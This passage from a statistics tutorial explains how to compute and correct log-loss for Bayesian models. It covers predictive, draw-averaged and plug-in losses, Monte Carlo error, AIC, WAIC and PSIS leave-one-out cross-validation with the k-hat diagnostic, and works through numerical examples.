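| Average loss over draws | 0.511 | 1.423 | 0.398 |
| Plug-in loss | 0.338 | 1.250 | 0.388 |

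The plug-in probability of 0.713 is further from 0.5 than the predictive probability of 0.667, so its log-loss is lower when the event happens and higher when it doesn't. The average loss over draws is the highest in every column.

### Why the average loss over draws is never the lowest

The curve of the logarithm bends downwards everywhere, so it never rises above any of its tangent lines. Let m be the mean of one column. The tangent at m gives, for every draw,

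ln pₛ ≤ ln m + (pₛ − m)/m

The differences pₛ − m average to zero over the draws, so averaging both sides shows that the mean of ln pₛ is at most ln m. Changing the signs reverses the inequality, so the average loss over draws is at least as large as the predictive loss, and the two are equal only if every draw gives the same probability. This is Jensen's inequality applied to the logarithm. In the example, the predictive loss is −ln 0.667, where 0.667 is the arithmetic mean of the three probabilities, and the average loss over draws is −ln 0.6, where 0.6 is their geometric mean.

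In logistic regression, the log probability is also a concave function of the log-odds, so by the same argument the plug-in loss at the posterior mean never exceeds the average loss over draws. The plug-in loss can be higher or lower than the predictive loss.

The size of the gap follows from writing ln pₛ as its mean over draws plus a deviation dₛ. The logarithm of the mean probability is then the mean of ln pₛ plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(dₛ). For small deviations, exp(dₛ) is about 1 + dₛ + dₛ²/2. The deviations average to zero and their squares average to v, the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, so the mean of exp(dₛ) is about 1 + v/2. Its logarithm, which is the gap between the two losses, is therefore about v/2.

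For the week of rain, half the variance of the log-likelihood across draws, averaged over the five days, is 0.0066, and the actual gap is 0.0065. The log-likelihood varies much more across draws for the single event, where the approximation gives 0.121 and the actual gap is 0.105. Vehtari and colleagues write out the full series, whose next term depends on how skewed the log-likelihood is across draws. For the single event this term is −0.013, which brings the estimate to 0.108. WAIC, covered in the next section, uses the same variance to correct in-sample loss.

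### Which question each number answers

The predictive loss is the right default for comparing models because it scores the Bayesian model's forecast. Here the forecast is 0.667, and whether the draws agreed makes no difference to a decision about that one event. A paper can state in one sentence that it uses this loss. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) does so by specifying that it integrates out parameter uncertainty before taking the logarithm.

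Stata's *bmastats lps*, which scores averages of linear regression models, reports the predictive loss under the name log predictive-score, with lower values better. In the manual's example, the mean loss for the logarithm of blood pressure, a continuous quantity, is −0.518 over 92 held-out people. The worst single loss is 4.862, and removing that person would lower the mean by about 0.06, more than forty times the largest difference between the three models the manual then compares. The command also includes the fitted observations unless the user selects held-out cases.

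The average loss over draws is the expected loss of a forecaster who picks one draw at random and uses its probabilities. Few people forecast this way, and *Evaluating model ensembles* describes this average as perhaps the crudest way to evaluate ensembles. Two models can give identical predictive probabilities for every case and still have different average losses because one model's draws vary more.

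Computing log-loss separately for each draw is appealing because it gives a distribution of losses, such as 0.497, 0.333 and 0.364 for the three rain draws. With 4,000 draws, the interval containing the middle 95% of the losses shows only how much the loss changes as the parameters vary within the posterior, with the observations held fixed. A model fitted to a million mornings would have nearly identical draws, so its interval for the same five days would be close to zero width, even though five days give very little information about its log-loss next month.

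In the wells model from the first section, the two kinds of uncertainty differ greatly in size. According to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, in large samples the total log-likelihood of the fitted data varies over the posterior like a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per parameter. The wells model has three coefficients, so the standard deviation of this total is about 1.2 nats. The uncertainty from having surveyed these 3,020 people and not others is much larger. Even if every forecast were 60% and correct 60% of the time, the individual losses would have a standard deviation of 0.20 nats, and their total would have a standard error of about 11 nats.

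The plug-in loss is the right measure when people will use a single set of parameters, as with a published risk calculator that has fixed coefficients. But it depends on how the analyst summarises the posterior. For the three draws, the loss is 0.338 using the mean on the logit scale, 0.223 using the median, and 0.405 using the mean on the probability scale. The predictive loss and the average loss over draws stay the same under any parameterisation of the model.

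### One observation at a time or all together

All three formulas score each observation separately. The alternative is to multiply along each row first, which gives the probability each draw assigned to the whole set of outcomes, and then average the products:

−(1/N) ln[ (1/S) Σₛ Πᵢ pₛᵢ ]

For the week of rain, the row products are 0.083, 0.189 and 0.162. Their mean is 0.145, which gives a joint loss of 0.387 per day, compared with 0.392 for the pointwise predictive loss.

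The joint loss scores a forecaster who updates after each day's observation. It rained on Monday, and the third draw had given rain the highest probability, so that draw gains weight and the forecast for Tuesday moves from 0.700 to 0.704. The sum of the losses of these updated forecasts equals the joint loss. The pointwise loss scores a forecaster who issues all five forecasts on Sunday night. With a single set of parameters there is nothing to update, so the two losses are equal if the observations are independent given the parameters.

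The joint and pointwise losses can differ greatly when the predicted probabilities for different observations are correlated across draws. Suppose one draw gives rain a probability of 0.9 in the first of two towns and 0.1 in the second, and another draw reverses these probabilities. The predictive probability is 0.5 in each town, so the pointwise loss is 0.693 per town whatever happens. Both draws give rain in both towns a probability of only 0.09, so if it rains in both, the joint loss is 1.204 per town. If it rains in only one, the joint loss is 0.446 per town.

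Someone planning for both towns at once would care about that pattern. For choosing between models, though, *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) points out that a test set gives only a very noisy estimate of the expected joint loss. A test set of 1,000 cases provides 1,000 pointwise losses, whose mean estimates the expected loss on another case, but only one joint loss from which to estimate the expected joint loss on another 1,000 cases. Splitting the test set into batches and scoring each batch jointly is a compromise. The pointwise loss also connects directly to cross-validation, although the analyst has to decide what counts as one observation.

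### Known groups and new groups

That decision matters most when the data come in groups, such as patients within hospitals. A hierarchical model estimates an effect for each hospital and a population distribution of these effects. The probability it assigns to a patient's outcome then depends on whether the patient's hospital was in the fitted data.

For a known hospital, every posterior draw contains that hospital's effect, and the analyst averages the resulting probabilities as usual. For a new hospital, a draw contains only the mean and spread of the population of hospital effects, so the analyst simulates a new effect from that population for each draw, computes the patient's probability from it, and averages. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* describes both calculations and treats them as valid, since they correspond to different uses of the model.

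Suppose hospitals' log-odds of a surgical complication are known to average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and one hospital's log-odds are known to be −0.5. For a patient at that hospital, the forecast probability of a complication is 38%, and the loss if one occurs is 0.974. For a patient at a new hospital, the forecast is 16% and the corresponding loss is 1.861. A common shortcut is a plug-in forecast that gives every new hospital the average log-odds, which results in a forecast of 12% and a loss of 2.127. This forecast is too low because, on the probability scale, unusually risky hospitals raise the mean more than unusually safe ones lower it.

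If two patients come from the same new hospital, the analyst must also choose between pointwise and joint averaging. Pointwise averaging scores each patient separately, while joint averaging uses the same simulated hospital effect for both and multiplies their probabilities before averaging. If both patients have complications, the loss per patient is 1.861 with pointwise averaging and 1.613 with joint averaging. The joint loss is lower because a complication in the first patient raises the predicted probability of one in the second from 16% to 26%.

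Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, define the prediction of a new group in this joint way. They also show that integrating out the group's own parameters makes the computation more accurate than sampling them along with the rest. Sampling is less accurate because the data from a hospital with hundreds of patients determine its effect precisely, and few simulated effects are close enough to give those data a reasonable probability.

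### Avoiding underflow

Multiplying many probabilities soon produces numbers too small for a computer to store. In double precision, anything below about exp(−745) becomes zero. The total log-likelihood of the wells data is around −1,968, so a program that computes the joint probability directly gets zero for every draw and an infinite loss. Bayesian software therefore stores logarithms, and the analyst averages probabilities without ever leaving the log scale. If ℓₛ is the stored log-probability for draw s, and M is the largest of these values, then

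ln[ (1/S) Σₛ exp(ℓₛ) ] = M + ln[ Σₛ exp(ℓₛ − M) ] − ln S

This is the log-sum-exp trick. The largest term in the sum is exactly 1, so the sum cannot underflow to zero. For three draws with log-probabilities of −1,000, −1,001 and −1,003, the sum is 1 + 0.368 + 0.050 = 1.418. Its logarithm is 0.349, and adding back −1,000 and subtracting ln 3 gives −1,000.75, so the loss is 1,000.75. Forgetting to subtract ln S is an easy mistake, and with 4,000 draws it makes every loss 8.29 too low.

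The analyst extracts the matrix of log-probabilities for the held-out cases, applies this formula to each column, and negates the mean of the results.

### How many draws are enough

A second run with a different random seed gives different draws and a slightly different loss. For one observation whose draws have mean probability m and standard deviation sd,

standard error of the loss ≈ sd / (m √ESS)

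Here ESS is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. It is usually smaller than S because successive MCMC draws resemble each other.

The computed loss is also too high on average, by about half the square of this standard error. This bias again comes from Jensen's inequality, and Vehtari and Bockting derive it, as do Gustafsson and Villani (2026) in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*. If each draw is equally likely to give the observed outcome a probability of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.3, the expected loss is 0.511 with one draw, 0.453 with two, 0.414 with ten and 0.406 with a hundred, falling towards the true predictive loss of 0.405. A thousand effective draws are therefore plenty for ordinary yes/no forecasts.

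The same draws score every held-out observation, so a few lucky draws can lower many losses at once. Combining the separate standard errors as if they were independent therefore understates the error of the total. The correct calculation sums pₛᵢ/mᵢ − 1 across each row, where mᵢ is the mean of column i, and divides the standard deviation of these row sums by √ESS. Vehtari and Bockting combine this standard error with the estimated bias of the total, and trust an estimate from refitted models only if the result is below 1 nat, or 0.0003 nats per person for the 3,020 people in the wells data. They advise against subtracting the estimated bias, because the estimate is accurate only when the bias is small and subtracting it adds noise.

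These formulas are unreliable when only a few draws give an event a substantial probability. Suppose one draw in 1,000 gives an event a probability of 0.5 and all the others give it 0.0001. The true predictive probability is 0.0006, so the loss is 7.42 if the event happens. With 500 independent draws, there is a 61% chance that none of the unusual draws appears. The computed loss is then 9.21, and the standard error is zero because all the draws agree. Vehtari and Bockting address this by fitting a curve to the largest values in the column, which allows for larger values that the draws missed.

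Outliers in continuous data cause the same problem. Gustafsson and Villani work out the bias for a normal model with known variance. If the posterior for the mean is as precise as one based on five observations and there are 1,000 effective draws, the bias is negligible for a typical observation, 0.04 nats for one six standard deviations out, and about 1 nat for one eight standard deviations out. The exponent in their formula grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the number of draws helps very little.

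They then applied a standard economic forecasting model to US growth, inflation and interest rates. They used its total log score over 200 quarters to choose a setting that controls how strongly the prior restrains the coefficients. Five runs of 5,000 draws gave settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. Most of the instability came from the third quarter of 1980, when interest rates fell unexpectedly. Even with 20,000 draws, the estimated score for that quarter varied by up to 4 or 5 nats between runs.

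Their remedy uses the marginal likelihood, the probability of a data set averaged over the prior. The log predictive score of the held-out data equals the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data. This method selected 0.50 in one run and 0.55 in the other four. It needs an accurate estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is not possible for some models, and for a single observation that is not an outlier it can be noisier than simple averaging. Using a model with heavier tails also reduces the problem, because more of its draws give the outlier a reasonable density.

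Whether the remaining Monte Carlo error matters depends on the comparison. *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models* (2026) left it out of the standard errors because it was negligible next to the variation between the 200 simulated data sets in each scenario. In *Laplace Bayesian transport maps for generative modeling of non-Gaussian climate fields* (2026), which used 10,000 draws per method, an approximation to the posterior that takes little computation scored better than MCMC in small samples. The paper did not treat this as evidence that the approximation was closer to the true posterior, citing the bias and Monte Carlo error of the scores. Each test case was a whole climate field, so every loss was a joint one.

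### Closed forms and averages over draws

Finite draws can also distort a comparison when only one of the models needs them. Petrillo (2025), in *On the Gaussian process limit of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, compared Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) with Gaussian process regression on 42 data sets. BART predicts with a sum of many small decision trees and needs MCMC. The Gaussian process regression, which is what BART becomes with infinitely many trees, has an exact formula for the density of the test outcomes.

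For BART, Petrillo averaged the joint density of the whole test set over 1,000 draws. For the Gaussian process he could compute this density from a formula, but he noticed that doing so gave a systematically lower log-loss than averaging over draws. To make the comparison fairer, he also drew samples from the Gaussian process and scored them the same way as BART's.

The discrepancy is in the direction that bias from finite draws would produce, and joint scoring makes that bias much worse. The largest test sets had more than 1,000 cases, so the total log-density can differ by many nats from one draw to the next. If it varies normally with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the logarithm of the exact average density is 50 nats above the log-density of a typical draw. The best of 1,000 draws is only about 32 nats above the typical draw, and after dividing the summed densities by 1,000, the logarithm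 of the computed average is about 26 nats above it.

Petrillo's remedy puts the same kind of error in both methods' scores, which is better than leaving it in only one. But the errors cancel only if both methods' draws vary by similar amounts, and the Gaussian process is no longer scored on its exact forecast. Pointwise scoring would have reduced the error itself, because the log-likelihood of a single point varies far less across draws than the sum over a thousand points.

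### Models that only simulate outcomes

Some software returns a simulated outcome for each posterior draw instead of a probability. For a yes/no event, the share of simulations in which it happened estimates the predictive probability, but the estimate is poor for rare events. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 67% chance that the event never happens in 4,000 simulations. The estimate is then zero, and the log-loss is infinite if the event does occur. Averaging the event's probability across draws avoids this problem.

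For continuous quantities, the analyst also has to turn the simulated values into a density. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared ways to do this on a problem with a known predictive distribution, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. Averaging the density that each draw assigns, as in the predictive loss described above, did far better than the other methods. With only 50 draws, it came closer to the true distribution, as measured by log-loss, than a kernel density estimate from 20,000 simulated values. (A kernel density estimate replaces each value with a small bump and adds up the bumps.) The kernel estimate also varied a lot between runs because log-loss is sensitive to the tails, where simulated values are scarce.

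Fitting a normal curve to the simulated values takes little computation, but the resulting score does not converge to the correct one unless the true predictive distribution is normal. In forecasts of US economic growth for 74 quarters, averaging the densities again gave the most stable scores across 16 separate chains.

The choice of density estimator can change which model has the better log-loss. In earlier unpublished versions of his work, Petrillo used a kernel density estimate, and the tuned Gaussian process had a strictly better log-loss profile than cross-validated BART. The ranking reversed when he replaced the kernel estimate. If a model's density can't be computed for a given draw, Krüger and colleagues suggest the continuous ranked probability score, which can be computed directly from simulated values.

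## How far in-sample loss falls below held-out loss

All three losses from the previous section are too low, on average, when computed on the data used to fit the model. Statisticians call the expected shortfall the optimism. For a correct model with k parameters and n observations, it is about k/n nats per observation.

### Where k/n comes from

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, whose true value is θ₀. Let L(θ) be the expected loss on a new observation and Lₙ(θ) the mean loss on the n observations used to fit the model. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ minimises Lₙ.

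Near its lowest point, a smooth curve is close to a parabola. Because log-loss is strictly proper, L has its lowest point at θ₀. If J is its curvature there,

L(θ̂) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ J (θ̂ − θ₀)²

The curve Lₙ has its lowest point at θ̂, and with many observations its curvature is also close to J. Moving from θ̂ to θ₀ therefore raises it by the same amount, which gives

Lₙ(θ̂) ≈ Lₙ(θ₀) − ½ J (θ̂ − θ₀)²

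The expected value of Lₙ(θ₀) is L(θ₀), because θ₀ does not depend on the data. Fitting lowers the in-sample loss and raises the held-out loss by the same amount, ½ J (θ̂ − θ₀)², so the gap between them is on average J (θ̂ − θ₀)².

The size of that term depends on how far θ̂ is from θ₀. The slope of Lₙ at θ₀ is an average of n independent slopes, each with mean zero and variance I, so its variance is I/n. On a parabola with curvature J, the distance from a point to the minimum is the slope at that point divided by J. The expected value of (θ̂ − θ₀)² is therefore I/(nJ²), and the expected value of the term is I/(2nJ). If the model is correct, I equals J, and this becomes 1/(2n). Each of k parameters contributes this amount, so the expected in-sample loss is k/(2n) below the expected loss at θ₀, the expected held-out loss is k/(2n) above it, and the optimism is k/n.

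The wells model has 3 coefficients and 3,020 observations, so its optimism is about 0.001, which is negligible next to its log-loss of 0.652. A model with 30 coefficients fitted to 300 patients has an optimism of about 0.1, which could easily exceed the real difference between two competing models.

The rule describes an average over many data sets. In Lindgren's simulation, with 4 parameters and 20 points, it predicts that the fitted model's log-loss will be 0.10 lower than the true model's in-sample and 0.10 higher on new data. In his single sample, it was 0.03 lower in-sample and 0.21 higher on new data, partly because the new points covered a wider range.

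### AIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, adds this correction to the in-sample loss. Per observation,

estimated held-out loss = in-sample plug-in loss + k/n

Akaike's version estimates twice the total loss instead of the mean, a convention the next section covers. AIC estimates the loss of a forecaster who uses the single best-fitting set of parameters, not one who averages over posterior draws, although the two losses are close when n is much larger than k.

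The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ½ ln(n) nats per parameter, compared with 1 nat for AIC. The BIC penalty is 1.5 nats for 20 observations and 4.0 for the 3,020 people in the wells survey. BIC approximates the probability of the data averaged over the prior, so a model can have a poor BIC and still predict new cases best.

### The three losses in a model with exact answers

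The approximations above can be checked in a model simple enough to solve exactly. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* works through observations from a normal distribution with known variance 1 and unknown mean, with a flat prior on the mean. The posterior for the mean is then a normal curve centred on the sample average with variance 1/n. With n = 20 the expected losses are:

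| Calculation | In-sample | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in loss | 1.394 | 1.444 | 0.050 |
| Predictive loss | 1.396 | 1.443 | 0.048 |
| Average loss over draws | 1.419 | 1.469 | 0.050 |
| Loss at the true mean | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0 |

The loss at the true mean is ½ ln(2π) + ½, or 1.419. The second term is half the average squared distance from the mean, and only this term changes in the plug-in row. The 20 observations lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so their average squared distance is 0.95 instead of 1. New observations have an average squared distance of 1.05 from the same sample average. Halving these gives 0.475 and 0.525, which differ by k/n = 0.05.

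The predictive loss uses a slightly wider normal curve, with variance 1.05, to allow for uncertainty about the mean. This makes the loss slightly higher in-sample and slightly lower on new data. The average loss over draws is 0.025 higher than both plug-in figures, because the squared distance between a draw and the sample average is 1/20 on average.

The last two rows have the same in-sample loss, which can be misleading. The in-sample average loss over draws, 1.419, underestimates both the held-out predictive loss (1.443) and the held-out average over draws (1.469). It can look already corrected for fitting because it is higher than the other two in-sample losses. In expectation, it equals the loss of a forecaster who knows the true mean, which nobody who estimates the mean from 20 observations can expect to match.

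### The general result

The pattern in the table is not special to the normal model. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, derived the four expected losses for almost any model and prior when n is large. Measured from the loss at the true parameter, they depend on two constants, λ and ν:

| Calculation | In-sample | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive loss | (λ − 2ν)/n | λ/n |
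| Average loss over draws | (λ − ν)/n | (λ + ν)/n |

In a regular model, different parameter values always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the truth. Both constants then equal k/2, so the predictive loss is −k/(2n) in-sample and +k/(2n) on new data, while the average loss over draws is 0 in-sample and k/n on new data.

Both rows have the same optimism, 2ν/n, and their in-sample losses differ by half that, ν/n. An analyst can therefore estimate the optimism without knowing the truth, by subtracting the in-sample predictive loss from the in-sample average over draws and doubling the result. In the normal model the difference is 0.023, so the estimated held-out predictive loss is 1.396 + 0.046 = 1.442, compared with a true value of 1.443. Adding 0.046 to the average over draws gives 1.465, compared with a true value of 1.469.

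This still works for singular models, where k/n fails. Suppose the data come from one normal distribution and the analyst fits a mixture of two. If the two components coincide, the mixing proportion doesn't affect the predictions, so the data cannot determine it. Neural networks and hidden Markov models have similar redundancies. In such models λ and ν generally differ from k/2 and from each other, so the in-sample average over draws no longer matches the loss at the true parameter.

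### When k/n is the wrong correction

The derivation used I = J, which holds only if the model is correct. Otherwise the optimism of the plug-in loss is I/(nJ) for one parameter and the trace of IJ⁻¹ divided by n for several, which is the correction used in Takeuchi's criterion. Suppose the true variance in the normal example is 4 but the model still assumes 1. The slopes then have variance I = 4 while the curvature J stays at 1, so the optimism with 20 observations is 0.20 instead of 0.05, and AIC corrects for only a quarter of it.

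Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, showed that the four formulas also hold for wrong models if losses are measured relative to the loss at the best parameter value. λ stays at k/2, and ν becomes half the trace of IJ⁻¹. In the example with variance 4, ν is 2, and the in-sample loss averaged over draws falls 0.075 below the loss of the best possible mean. Treating this average as a corrected loss gives a larger error than it would with a correct model.

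Strong priors shrink the gap between in-sample and held-out loss. If the prior for the mean is worth m observations, it pulls the estimate away from the data, and the optimism of the plug-in loss at the posterior mean falls from 1/n to 1/(n + m). With 20 observations and a prior worth another 20, the optimism is 0.025 instead of 0.05, as if the model had only half a parameter. Hierarchical models behave similarly. A model of a teaching programme in eight schools has one effect per school, but it pulls the effects towards a common average, so it adapts to the data like a model with between one and eight parameters.

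The effective number of parameters can also depend on the data. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* gives the example of a mean that cannot be negative but has an otherwise flat prior. If the data indicate a mean near zero, the constraint supplies about half the information, and the model has about half an effective parameter. If they indicate a large positive mean, the constraint is irrelevant, and the model has one effective parameter.

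The parabola argument also assumes that n is much larger than k. Consider a linear regression with known noise variance 1, ten normally distributed predictors and 20 observations. The expected in-sample plug-in loss is 1.169. For new outcomes at the same 20 settings of the predictors, it is 1.669, so the gap is exactly k/n = 0.5. For new cases with new predictor values, it is 1.974, and the gap grows to 0.81 because, with so few observations, new cases often fall where the fitted ones provide little information. Averaging over the posterior reduces the expected loss on new cases to at most 1.79.

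### A single test set

Where k/n cannot be trusted, the analyst can measure held-out loss directly by setting some observations aside at random, fitting the model to the rest, and averaging the losses on the ones set aside. This takes one fit, or two if the analyst then refits the model to all the data for later use.

The held-out estimate is slightly too high for the final model, which is fitted to all the data. With a fifth of the data set aside, the excess loss from estimating the parameters is k/(2 × 0.8n) instead of k/(2n), a difference of k/(8n). For the wells model, that would be 0.0001. The noise in the estimate would be much larger. If the individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier calculation, their mean over the 604 people held out has a standard error of 0.008. In small data sets, the result may depend mostly on which few cases are held out.

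Repeating the analysis with other random splits shows how much the result depends on which cases the analyst happened to set aside, which a single split cannot show. A test set also stops being held-out data when people use it repeatedly to choose between models, because the choice then partly reflects chance features of that set.

### K-fold cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation uses every observation for testing. The analyst

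1. divides the observations at random into K groups of equal size, called folds;
2. fits the model K times, leaving out one fold each time;
3. predicts each observation from the fit that left it out, averaging probabilities over that fit's draws; and
4. averages the n losses.

K-fold cross-validation requires K fits, each with its own draws and convergence checks. Each fit uses a fraction (K − 1)/K of the data, so the estimate is too high by about k/(2n(K − 1)). With 5 folds this bias is k/(8n), the same as for the single test set, but the estimate is based on all n observations. With 10 folds it is k/(18n). Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, considers the bias usually negligible with more than ten folds if the effective number of parameters is much less than n. Burman's formula corrects most of the bias, but tends to add so much variance that there is no real benefit.

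Results vary with the random division, and a large change from one division to another is a sign of trouble. Averaging over several divisions reduces this variation, but each additional division requires K more fits. Random folds are wrong for some questions, such as predicting future periods or new groups, which a later section covers.

Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo*, run all the folds at the same time on a graphics processor, which can take about as long as one ordinary fit. They also shorten each chain's start-up phase by reusing information from the fit to all the data. In one example they left out each of 50 groups in turn and ran four chains per fit, or 200 chains in total. The comparison between two models settled after a few hundred iterations, because the limited number of observations caused far more uncertainty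 than the limited number of draws.

### Leaving out one observation without refitting

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K = n, so each fit leaves out a single observation. Its bias from smaller training sets is only about k/(2n²). Running it directly would take 3,020 fits for the wells model. For most Bayesian models one fit is enough, because an analyst can remove an observation from the posterior by reweighting the draws.

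The posterior given all the data is proportional to the posterior without observation i, multiplied by the probability each parameter value gives to that observation. Dividing by that probability undoes the multiplication. So draw s gets the weight

rₛ = 1/pₛᵢ

and the weighted average of the pₛᵢ estimates the probability that a model fitted to the other observations would give to observation i. With these weights, the average simplifies to the harmonic mean of the column, S / Σₛ(1/pₛᵢ).

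Suppose the three draws gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to an event that happened and was among the fitted data. The weights are the reciprocals of these probabilities, 1.11, 1.25 and 3.33. The harmonic mean of the probabilities is 0.527, so the leave-one-out loss is 0.641, compared with an in-sample predictive loss of 0.405. The draw that predicted the event worst has the largest weight because including the event in the fitted data made that draw less likely.

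This is also the weakness of the method. A draw that gives an observation a very small probability gets an enormous weight, and one or two such draws can dominate the average. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) reduces the problem by smoothing the largest weights. For each observation, the software

1. computes the S weights from the column of the matrix;
2. fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible curve for long tails, to the largest of them;
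3. replaces those weights with the values expected from the fitted curve, in the same order;
4. caps the weights so that none can be extreme; and
5. computes the weighted average of the probabilities.

The number of weights used to fit the curve and the cap on the weights have changed over time. Vehtari and colleagues fitted the curve to the largest 20% of the weights, which is 800 out of 4,000, and capped each weight at S^(3/4) times the average. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) used the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, which is about 190 out of 4,000, and capped the weights at the largest original one. Under either rule, the calculation starts from the matrix of log-probabilities the analyst already has, so it usually takes much less time than fitting the model.

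### The k-hat diagnostic

The fitted curve has a shape parameter, k̂ (pronounced "k-hat"), which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. It is unrelated to the number of parameters, k. The weights have a finite variance when k̂ is below 0.5, a finite mean but infinite variance when it is between 0.5 and 1, and no finite mean when it is 1 or more.

A simple case shows what makes the shape large. Suppose each school in a hierarchical model has a single normal measurement with standard error σ, and the schools' true effects vary with a known standard deviation τ. Removing a school's measurement gives weights whose theoretical shape is τ²/(τ² + σ²). This is the share of the information about the school's effect that comes from its own measurement rather than from the other schools. The shape is 0.5 when τ equals σ and 0.8 when τ is twice σ. The method works poorly when one observation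 supplies most of the information about a parameter.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) found that estimates remain useful in practice up to about 0.7, even though the variance of the weights is infinite above 0.5. Older advice therefore gave fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The current threshold depends on the number of draws S:

threshold = min(1 − 1/log₁₀(S), 0.7)

This gives 0.50 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.70 for more than about 2,200. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) applies the same rule to leaving out whole groups. The manual for loo, the standard R package for these calculations, interprets the values as follows (Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues 2026, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models*).

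| k̂ | Reliability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The estimate and its Monte Carlo error are reliable | None needed |
| From the threshold to 0.7 | Unreliable, with too few draws | Take more than 2,200 draws |
| From 0.7 to 1 | Large bias | Refit, transform the draws or change the model |
| 1 or more | The weights have no finite mean, so the estimate is not well defined | As above |

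The package counts all draws, so the threshold is a little too lenient if the effective sample size is below 2,200.

If only a few observations have high values, the analyst can refit the model without each of them in turn, and each refit takes about as long as the original fit. If there are more than about ten, 10-fold cross-validation needs fewer fits. Moment matching, which shifts and rescales the existing draws to resemble the leave-one-out posterior, often makes refitting unnecessary.

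More draws do not always help. When Vehtari and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to leukaemia survival data, k̂ for one patient stayed above 1 however long they sampled, and the estimate did not converge. In another example, with 21 daily measurements from a chemical plant, the final measurement caused the problem. Replacing the normal distribution for the errors with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, lowered both k̂ and the error of the estimate.

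That second remedy works because a high k̂ marks an observation that is surprising under the model, which can result from a data-entry mistake or an unsuitable model. A high k̂ can be harmless for censored data, where the analyst knows only that a value exceeded some limit, because the observation may have little influence. High values also matter less when a model is so bad that the analyst will discard it anyway.

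### How the in-sample, average and leave-one-out losses are related

The harmonic mean of a column is never above its arithmetic or geometric mean, so the leave-one-out loss is never lower than the other two losses. Vehtari and colleagues extend the series from the previous section to the leave-one-out loss, which gives the size of the gaps between the three losses.

For one observation, let a be the mean of ln pₛ over the draws, v its variance, and c its third central moment, which measures how lopsided the values are. Then

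in-sample predictive loss ≈ −a − v/2 − c/6

average loss over draws = −a

leave-one-out loss ≈ −a + v/2 − c/6

Ignoring the term in c, the average loss over draws is halfway between the in-sample and held-out losses. It removes about half the optimism, which is why it looked corrected in the normal model but was still too low. If the week of rain forecasts had come from a model fitted to those same five days, the in-sample loss would be 0.392, the average over draws 0.398 and the held-out loss 0.405.

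### WAIC

The first and last lines of the expansion differ by v. Adding v to the in-sample loss therefore approximates the leave-one-out loss without any reweighting, and this is the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). To compute it, the analyst

1. computes the in-sample predictive loss of each observation;
2. computes the variance of that observation's log-probability across the draws; and
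3. adds the two and averages over the observations.

For the single event with three draws, the variance is 0.243, so WAIC gives 0.648, and the harmonic mean gives 0.641. This variance divides by the number of draws, while software divides by one fewer, which makes no practical difference with thousands of draws. Watanabe's 2007 version of the penalty was twice the difference between the average loss over draws and the predictive loss. It also equals v to a first approximation, but Gelman and his co-authors recommend the variance because its series expansion is closer to that of leave-one-out.

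WAIC takes almost no computation and uses all n observations, so it has no bias from smaller training sets. Its terms after c match the expansion of the in-sample loss instead of the leave-one-out loss, which makes WAIC too low when those terms are not small. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) proved that the difference between WAIC and the leave-one-out loss vanishes as the sample grows.

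A posterior variance of the log-likelihood above 0.4 for any single observation is a sign that WAIC is failing. Vehtari and colleagues based this limit on simulations, not theory. A PSIS k̂ above its threshold is also a warning about WAIC. The manual for the loo package recommends PSIS over WAIC because PSIS has better diagnostics, and Vehtari keeps WAIC in the package only for comparison. When the effective number of parameters is far below n, WAIC tends to have a slightly smaller error than PSIS, but both errors are tiny.

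The deviance information criterion (DIC) is an older, related measure that became popular through the BUGS software. It starts from the plug-in loss at the posterior mean and adds twice the difference between the average loss over posterior draws and that plug-in loss. In the normal model this gives 1.394 + 2 × 0.025 = 1.444, the same as AIC. Like the plug-in loss, DIC depends on how the analyst parameterizes the model. Its penalty can be negative when the posterior mean is far from the most probable value.

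### The same corrections on real data

Douglas Hibbs's "bread and peace" model predicts the incumbent party's share of the vote in US presidential elections from income growth. Gelman and his co-authors fitted a simple version to 15 elections, with three parameters: an intercept, a slope and a residual standard deviation. The table shows total losses over these elections.

| Method | In-sample loss | Correction | Estimated held-out loss |
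|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 40.3 | 3.0 | 43.3 |
| DIC | 40.5 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| WAIC | 40.9 | 2.7 | 43.6 |
| Leave-one-out, 15 refits | 40.9 | 2.9 | 43.8 |

All four corrections are close to the number of parameters, or about 0.2 nats per election. The in-sample average over draws is 42.0, which makes up only 1.1 of the 2.9 nats by which the predictive loss is too low.

In the normal model with 20 observations, the target is known, so we can calculate each estimator's bias exactly. The held-out predictive loss is 1.4433.

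| Estimator | Fits | Expected estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test set of 4 | 1 | 1.4493 | +0.0059 |
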